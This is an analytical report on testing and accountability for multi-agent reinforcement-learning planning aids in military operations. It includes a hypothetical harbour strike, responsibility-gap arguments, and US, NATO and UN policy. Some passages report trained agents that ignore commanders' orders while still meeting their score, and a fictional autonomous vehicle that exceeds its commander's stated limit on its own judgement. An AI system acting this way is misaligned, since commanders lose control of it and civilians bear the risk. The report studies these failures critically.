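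Each kind of agent was trained only once, so the higher win rates may be partly due to luck in training, which strongly affected scores in CAGE 4. The finding about obedience is more secure, because one example is enough to show that an agent can meet its success target without responding to the order.

### Lost links and new versions

A force that expects jamming needs a fallback for agents that lose contact, such as holding position, going home or finishing the task. Fallbacks that are sensible for each unit alone can conflict. If the jamming aircraft goes home when its link fails but the strike aircraft carries on, the strike aircraft attacks alone, which scored −12 in the earlier example. Designers therefore have to choose fallbacks for the team as a whole.

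One option is to give orders that expire, because a drone can follow a time limit without a communications link. If permission to attack lasts ten minutes unless somebody renews it, a drone that misses a cancellation will stop within ten minutes. But the enemy can then stop the attack by jamming its link for ten minutes. Longer permissions make jamming less useful but mistakes harder to reverse. Testing is also laborious, because eight drones have 256 combinations of working and failed links. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each combination would take about 300 trials without a failure, or 76,800 trials in all.

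Retraining produces a new policy, even when it changes only a few weights, and the old test results don't automatically apply to it. Suppose an update lowers the true win rate from 91% to 85%. Testing the old and new versions in 200 battles each gives less than an even chance of detecting the drop. For an 80% chance, each version needs about 460 battles, or somewhat fewer if both fight from the same starting positions.

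Agents that keep memories between missions can change without an update. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested version and giving it some of the same live inputs, to see whether the two now behave differently. A MARL policy with fixed weights, whose memory resets before each mission, avoids this problem, but replacing one of its teammates would still require new tests of the team.

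### Testing people and software together

Many safety arguments assume that a person will catch the software's mistakes. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say that testers rarely check this assumption. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a summary of a conference session in Seoul, they want tests to treat the operator as part of the system. In their example, software that is 95% reliable may do worse than software that is 90% reliable but easier to correct. If operators correct a fifth of the first system's errors and four-fifths of the second's, reliability rises to 96% and 98%, ignoring cases where they overrule a correct answer.

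Software can be tested in thousands of trials, but Helmer and colleagues expect to get tens of human participants at best. If 30 operators each face one dangerous recommendation and all reject it, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Simulated operators would allow more trials, but nobody has a validated way to model them. Each operator can face more cases, but operators soon learn that the test contains traps and may become more watchful than on an ordinary night shift. Boardman, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, adds that forces must retest when the conditions of use change, and may have to do so quickly and in the theatre of war.

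### Official guidance and its critics

In American practice, developmental testing looks for faults while engineers can still fix them, and operational testing checks whether military users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets policy and procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Two guides to developmental testing followed, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. Legal reviews of new weapons are a separate process.

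The Pentagon acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging. For autonomous systems in contested environments, the Department of War calls for repeated evaluation as their abilities grow. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's test office, likewise want testing to start at the beginning of a system's life and happen more than once.

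Richard and colleagues think that more testing won't be enough by itself. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and found eight common assumptions that AI agents weaken, including that trials are independent, that old results stay valid and that tests of the parts predict how the whole system will behave. They are mainly concerned with the argument that connects a test result to a claim about the fielded system. For example, software might propose moving a maintenance unit or, an hour before the main attack, moving the unit that screens it. A conventional test plan could treat both as "reassign a unit" and try only the first, so the software would pass without being tested on the dangerous case.

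The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, its software for presenting target options. Richard and colleagues doubt that current methods can support such broad promises for any system of this kind. They recommend narrower claims, such as that an agent is fit for one role under stated conditions, along with rules that software checks before any high-consequence action. Makers of self-driving cars already define operating conditions this way, but roads and weather are easier to list than what an enemy might do.

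Their criticism is based on a review of methods and invented scenarios, not on tests of a military system, and it concerns mainly agents built on language models. Many of the remedies they list are new and unproven in command and control. Where evidence is missing, they propose that a named person take responsibility for the remaining risk and that approval expire under set conditions. An expiry rule works only if somebody is willing to withdraw the system when approval expires, which would be hard during a war if the staff had come to depend on it.

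## Who is accountable: legal and ethical analysis

Naming a person to accept the remaining risk determines who signs for it, but not whether that person deserves blame when something goes wrong. Lawyers and philosophers already disagree about this for a single autonomous weapon. The question is harder for a team of learning agents that moves forces among several services, as a hypothetical case shows.

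### Eleven deaths in a harbour

Suppose a coalition is trying to reopen a strait. At 13:50 an allied navy's drone sees a missile launcher parked beside a harbour warehouse, with no civilians nearby. A MARL planning aid proposes that the drone fly north to look for a second launcher, a US Navy aircraft jam the radars around the harbour, and an uncrewed US Air Force aircraft strike the launcher at 14:05. An officer has 20 seconds to decide and approves the plan at 13:51. At 13:58 passengers from a ferry take shelter in the warehouse. The harbour master tries to warn the coalition by radio, but the jamming blocks the call. The strike destroys the launcher and kills eleven passengers.

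Each of the three assignments made sense by itself, but together they left the site unwatched for 14 minutes and cut off the only person who could have reported the change. The officer's screen listed the assignments but neither of these effects.

Suppose also that testers had earlier run the software through 400 simulated harbour missions. In three of them, it struck a site that nobody had watched for more than ten minutes.

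| | Knew | Could foresee | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The software's purpose and a summary of the tests | Civilians moving around a working harbour | The rules for using it, such as a maximum age for the last observation |
| Approving officer | At 13:50, a launcher and no civilians in view | The gap in surveillance, given time to trace the drone's new route | This plan, by rejecting or delaying it |
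| Developers | The reward function gave points for finding and destroying launchers, and none for keeping watch | Agents pulling drones away from sites they had already checked | The reward function and the display, before delivery |
| Testers | Three bad missions in 400 | More of the same in service | Their advice on whether to field the software |
| State | All of this, though perhaps no single official had read it all | Such strikes somewhere, once use became routine | Whether to field the software, and how much time and staff approval gets |

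The state was better able than the approving officer to foresee a strike on an unwatched site. The chance of one in any single plan was about 0.75%, so the officer had little reason to expect it that afternoon. Over 200 such plans, the chance of at least one is about 78%. This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases (the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%), and most such strikes might hurt nobody. Still, a ministry that had read the test report could expect one to happen eventually.

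The deaths are not automatically unlawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to aim only at military targets, to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and to take all feasible precautions. Courts judge these decisions on the information reasonably available at the time. The launcher was a lawful target, and with no civilians in view the expected harm was low. The coalition's case is weakest on precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, places this duty on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and a planner could probably have left the drone in place for another 14 minutes. An investigator might therefore conclude that the coalition broke the law even though nobody committed a war crime, because war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness.

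### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning, its behaviour comes partly from experience that neither of them chose. Matthias argued that nobody can then fairly take the blame for some of its actions.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), using the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers might not be to blame if they had warned that the aircraft could choose badly. Blaming the commander seems unfair if the aircraft chose the target itself. Punishing the aircraft is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody who can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes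 that using such weapons would be wrong.

The harbour case only partly fits this argument. The policy's weights were fixed, the testers had seen the fault, and a person approved the target. The remaining accountability gap exists because each person knew one piece and nobody put the pieces together. This problem is older than software, and inquiries into shipwrecks and hospital deaths often find it.

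In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) deny that a responsibility gap exists. They argue that a hierarchy of human decisions leads to the use of every such system, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They are right about the decisions, but showing that people contributed to the deaths doesn't fully answer Sparrow's question of whether any of them had enough knowledge and control to deserve punishment.

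The usual legal answer is command responsibility. A commander can be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and the approving officer made an honest mistake. The commander could still be directly liable, for example for ordering routine use of the software after reading that it strikes unwatched sites in crowded harbours. The wording of the test summary the commander read could therefore decide the case.

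Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual is found guilty, and it owes compensation if that conduct broke the law. This works well when knowledge is divided among the tester, the officer and the ministry, because the law can attribute all their acts to one state. But the victims' families usually have no court that can make a foreign state pay, and a payment from the treasury may not change how anyone behaves. In a coalition, each state may also blame another for the mistake.

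Another reply is that the main duty falls on those who field the system. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare military robots with bridges and other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable failure rate. Whoever sets the rate too high, builds a product that exceeds it or uses the product outside its limits is to blame. If everyone keeps to a fair standard, some deaths may be nobody's fault. In the harbour case, this view focuses on the official who accepted three bad missions in 400, which seems right. It is less clear that the standard was fair, because the ferry passengers carried the risk and had no say in it.

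The approving officer is the easiest person to blame and had the least time to prevent the deaths. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Automation bias makes the officer's position worse, because a staff that has approved 150 good plans will tend to trust the next one. Blaming the officer is fair if they ignored a clear warning on the screen, but if the screen showed no warning, punishing them would mostly protect the people who designed the job.

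### What several learning agents add

With one agent, an investigator can at least ask which action caused the harm. In the harbour, the harm required all three actions. The drone would have seen the passengers if it had stayed, the warning would have arrived without the jamming, and nobody would have died without the strike.

The credit assignment methods used in training measure each agent's contribution, but they are not a sound way to divide the blame. Suppose the designers had scored this outcome at −30 and any outcome without deaths at 0. If we compare what happened with what would have happened had one agent done something harmless, each of the three agents gets −30. The total is −90, three times the harm. We could divide the −30 equally instead, but that would be a bookkeeping rule and would not reflect fault.

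The comparison can also miss a cause completely. If two aircraft had been jamming the harbour, and either could have blocked the warning alone, removing one would have changed nothing, so both would score zero.

A larger problem is that credit depends on the reward function. The developers in this case awarded points for destroying launchers but left civilians out of the score. If a destroyed launcher earned 10 points, each agent would get +10, because changing any of the three moves would have led the coalition to call off the strike. Training on this event would make all three moves more likely. Credit assignment measures how much an action helped the score, but blame depends on what somebody ought to have done, and agents have no duties. The calculation is still evidence that the three moves interacted, which helps trace responsibility to the people who chose the score and allowed the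 software to reassign all three aircraft together.

Learning also makes the fault harder to locate in the software. In a hand-written planner, an engineer might find the line that lets a drone leave a site after one look. In a trained team, the same behavior may depend on thousands of weights in three networks, each of which adapted to the others. Nobody decided to leave sites unwatched, but the developers did decide what the simulator would contain. If its civilians never moved, training gave the agents no incentive to keep watching.

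### Records as evidence

An investigation of the harbour strike would need records of the final order, what each agent observed and when, the version of each policy, the messages between agents, the state of the communications links, the plans the software evaluated, and what the officer saw and for how long. Engineers could rerun the decision with the same inputs, policy versions and random numbers. They could then change one item, such as the points for keeping watch, retrain the agents and see whether the drone stays.

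The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and understand, but it leaves the details to each programme. Fifty agents that each record a kilobyte ten times a second produce about 43 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store but much harder to send over a jammed radio network. Each vehicle therefore has to keep its own record, which the enemy may destroy or capture. In our case, two American services, an ally and a contractor would also hold the records, possibly under different secrecy rules and with clocks that disagree by several seconds, a significant difference when the whole approval took 20 seconds.

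A log can show that the officer opened the plan for 20 seconds and pressed a button, but not whether the officer understood that the drone was leaving. An armed force that records only the approval has evidence against the officer and very little about everyone else, so the records also need to include test reports, changes to the reward function and the decision to field the software.

### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

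Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews by Ekelhof and Eklund, find four recurring elements. People need training and clear information about the system and its surroundings. They also need a way to intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening. The system has to be predictable and reliable, and a framework for accountability has to cover its whole life. The UN's expert group now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

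The officer in the harbour had formal control because pressing one button could have stopped everything. But the screen left out the most important consequence, and 20 seconds was too short to work it out, so control was not meaningful by the standard of these four elements. The standard correctly identifies the fault, but it doesn't cover what to do when the launcher will drive away in five minutes and a proper check takes ten.

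Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the concept with meaningful human command. They argue that direct supervision loses the speed of autonomous systems and fails when the enemy cuts the link. Under their proposal, a commander would state the purpose, limits and desired outcome, and the machine would decide how to achieve it, much as a junior officer does under mission command. They took the phrase from Kate Devitt but use it differently. In 2023 she proposed written directives for machines, modelled on the ones patients leave for their doctors.

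Their example is a fictional evacuation. A commander tells an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, to value concealment over speed, and to report with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle sends a report, learns that it has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards. Dust had already slowed the vehicle, adding 2–3% to the journey, so if the 7% is additional, the total increase was about twice the limit.

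That choice makes sense for an evacuation vehicle, because waiting could kill the patient. For a strike, going ahead could kill people and waiting usually means losing a target. Directive 3000.09 takes the opposite approach for weapons, requiring a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The evacuation vehicle determined on its own that its limit was flexible, but the two rules can coexist only if the commander decides beforehand which limits a machine may exceed and which it may not.

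Commanders can keep meaningful human command under time pressure by setting rules in advance. Suppose the commander had ruled, a day earlier, that no aircraft may strike a site in the harbour unless somebody has watched it during the last two minutes. Software could have checked this instantly, the officer's 20 seconds would have been enough to check for exceptions, and the ferry passengers would probably have lived. The rule would also have slowed the search for the second launcher, and it is the commander's job to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

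With MARL, though, somebody has to translate the commander's instructions into limits the agents will follow. The reward function is fixed long before the mission, and even agents trained to take commands may ignore some. In one strategy game, an army of such agents advanced no further when ordered to attack. A shield that blocks strikes on sites that aren't under observation is more dependable than training agents to obey.

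Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines, but limits on the task can be lost in the process. If a commander accepts a delay of ten minutes and three agents each apply the full ten minutes to their own part, the mission may run half an hour late. In the harbour, no particular agent was responsible for keeping civilians safe. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the whole unit, backed by established military rules and discipline. That suits the way armies work, but a court that tries individuals would still have to decide who in the unit failed.

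In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, keep the older term but widen it. They treat control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and circumstances. Several people exercise it over a long period, some before the mission and some during it. The researchers tried parts of the method on a search-and-rescue task with soldiers and robots, so their study, like the evacuation story, doesn't test a decision to attack.

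This view has an advantage for decision support in multi-domain operations because most of the influence on the harbour plan came before 13:50, from people who were nowhere near the screen. Directions given in advance also still apply if the link is lost. The risk is that when control is spread over fifty people, none of them feels it is theirs. A force using this approach would need a list of who sets each limit, who may relax it and when that permission ends. With such a list, the practical difference between the Dutch version of control and the Australian version of command is fairly small. The main remaining dispute is whether a machine may reinterpret its orders when it can't reach anyone.

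### Who may give which order

A plan that moves forces among services needs people with the authority to order each part of it. In the American system, the services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commanders direct them in operations. Some of those commanders are responsible for a region, and others for a function such as cyber or space. A regional commander can delegate control of aircraft and ships to subordinates, but often has to ask another command for a cyber attack or satellite support. Some cyber operations need approval from an even higher level.

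Bureaucracy is not the only reason for this. A cyber attack can reveal access that an intelligence service spent a year obtaining, and turning a satellite towards the strait may leave another area unwatched. In *Multiple Dilemmas* (2020), Miranda Priebe and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified divided authorities and separate planning processes as obstacles to all-domain operations. If a cyber approval takes six hours, the staff has to get it in advance or do without the cyber attack, however fast the software plans. Advance approval saves time, but the person who gives it knows less about the circumstances of the attack.

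Coalitions add national limits. NATO members keep full command of their forces and lend the alliance only a defined degree of control, often with restrictions on what those forces may do. Members' legal obligations also differ. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I and the treaty banning cluster munitions, and the United States has joined neither. A planner that treated a British and an American frigate as interchangeable could give the British crew a task that British law forbids.

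One press of a button in the harbour therefore combined three acts. The officer could order the strike and the jamming if the joint commander had delegated control of both aircraft, but could probably only request the allied drone. If an allied watch officer then released the drone without knowing about the strike, that person also contributed to the deaths, with even less information than the first officer.

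Designers can build these rules into the software by blocking any assignment that the user is not authorized to order. For 40 units and 12 kinds of task, this takes a table of 480 entries, and some entries change whenever a unit moves to a new commander. An out-of-date entry could let the agents produce an unlawful order that looks routine. Research simulators mostly avoid the issue by letting a side's agents use all of its units.

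The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would simplify part of this for the United States by putting scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The Pentagon wants "service-like authorities" for it, and Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 set a deadline of 31 December for consulting Congress and stated that the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if legislation doesn't come. The command's mission in the memo is largely to build and sustain uncrewed forces, and owning the drones would not by itself determine who may order one to strike in another commander's region.

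### Rules for weapons and rules for planning software

| Rule | Does it reach planning software? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict on attacks | Yes, through the people who plan and decide | Binding law |
| Legal review of new weapons | Disputed | Binding for parties to Additional Protocol I; American policy also requires reviews |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Mostly no | Pentagon policy |
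| US AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes | Pentagon policy |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | Yes | Presidential direction |
| NATO principles of responsible use | Yes | Political commitment |
| British policy on dependable AI | Yes | Ministry policy |
| UN weapons convention | No specific rules yet | Talks until 2028 |

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of these on autonomy, but it would barely affect the harbour plan. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms such as the surveillance drone, to cyber capabilities, or to systems that aren't weapons. An autonomous jammer might count as a weapon, but non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt from senior review. The directive does cover the strike aircraft, but it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds and ranks them.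 Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review either, so the officer's 20-second decision would keep the whole plan out of the Pentagon's strictest procedure.

If the aircraft could choose its own targets, senior officials would normally have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They would check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review, which matters when developers retrain policies. Testing must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, a requirement well suited to multi-agent systems. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

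CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. That would bring tools like the harbour planner under review. Officials would also have to decide which software counts, because weather forecasts influence strikes too. A workable test might be whether the software names a target or changes what people can see before an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

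The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the 3 September deadline or since, so the provisions above come from the 2023 text. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to warn about a revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit human judgement over force. A Senate panel has since backed its own provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though the panel's approval does not make them law.

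NSPM-11 covers all AI in national security, including planning tools. It requires these systems to be reliable and controllable and to operate within the law. Its accountability section holds commanders at every level responsible on matters of free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but doesn't mention foreign civilians killed in an attack. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a machine that delegates to other machines can't be part of it. Another provision bars companies from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the harbour planner's developers discovered the fault after delivery, they could report it and offer a correction, but the government would decide whether to stop using the software.

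The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mostly about speed. It treats slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and calls for contracts to permit any lawful use. One of its leading projects is Agent Network, which shows commanders target options. The strategy can't waive the law of armed conflict, but it could shorten the reviews from which a commander would learn of three bad missions in 400.

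NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits members to lawful, traceable and governable AI with clear human responsibility. It applies to any military use, but each member must implement it. Britain's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) also covers all kinds of AI and requires named senior people to take charge of its risks. For weapons, Britain separately insists on human involvement appropriate to the context. The NATO strategy and JSP 936 both apply to the harbour planner more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, but a bereaved family couldn't sue under either.

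### The UN talks of November 2026

The parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed the negotiations. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour worldwide and about a dozen against. Halfway through the meeting, the group put the number of supporters at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The lower figure may include only countries that attended or spoke.

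A majority wasn't enough, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording supports the account.

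In earlier rounds of the talks, the United States argued that existing law already covers every weapon, that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and that a ban is premature while states disagree about what it would cover. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. India has called a binding treaty premature. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a drone's software will wait for a person to approve an attack, so a state that complied could face one that didn't.

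The harbour case partly supports the first argument, since the existing duty to take precautions already applies to the plan. But that duty sets no standard for how recent an observation must be, how long an officer needs or what records a force must keep. States could settle these points in a treaty, in military manuals or through joint practice among allies. The claim about precision is also empirical, and armed forces have published very little that outsiders could use to check it.

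Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control. Even rules that strong might not cover the harbour planner, because the Geneva talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a human intervened for 20 seconds in the harbour.
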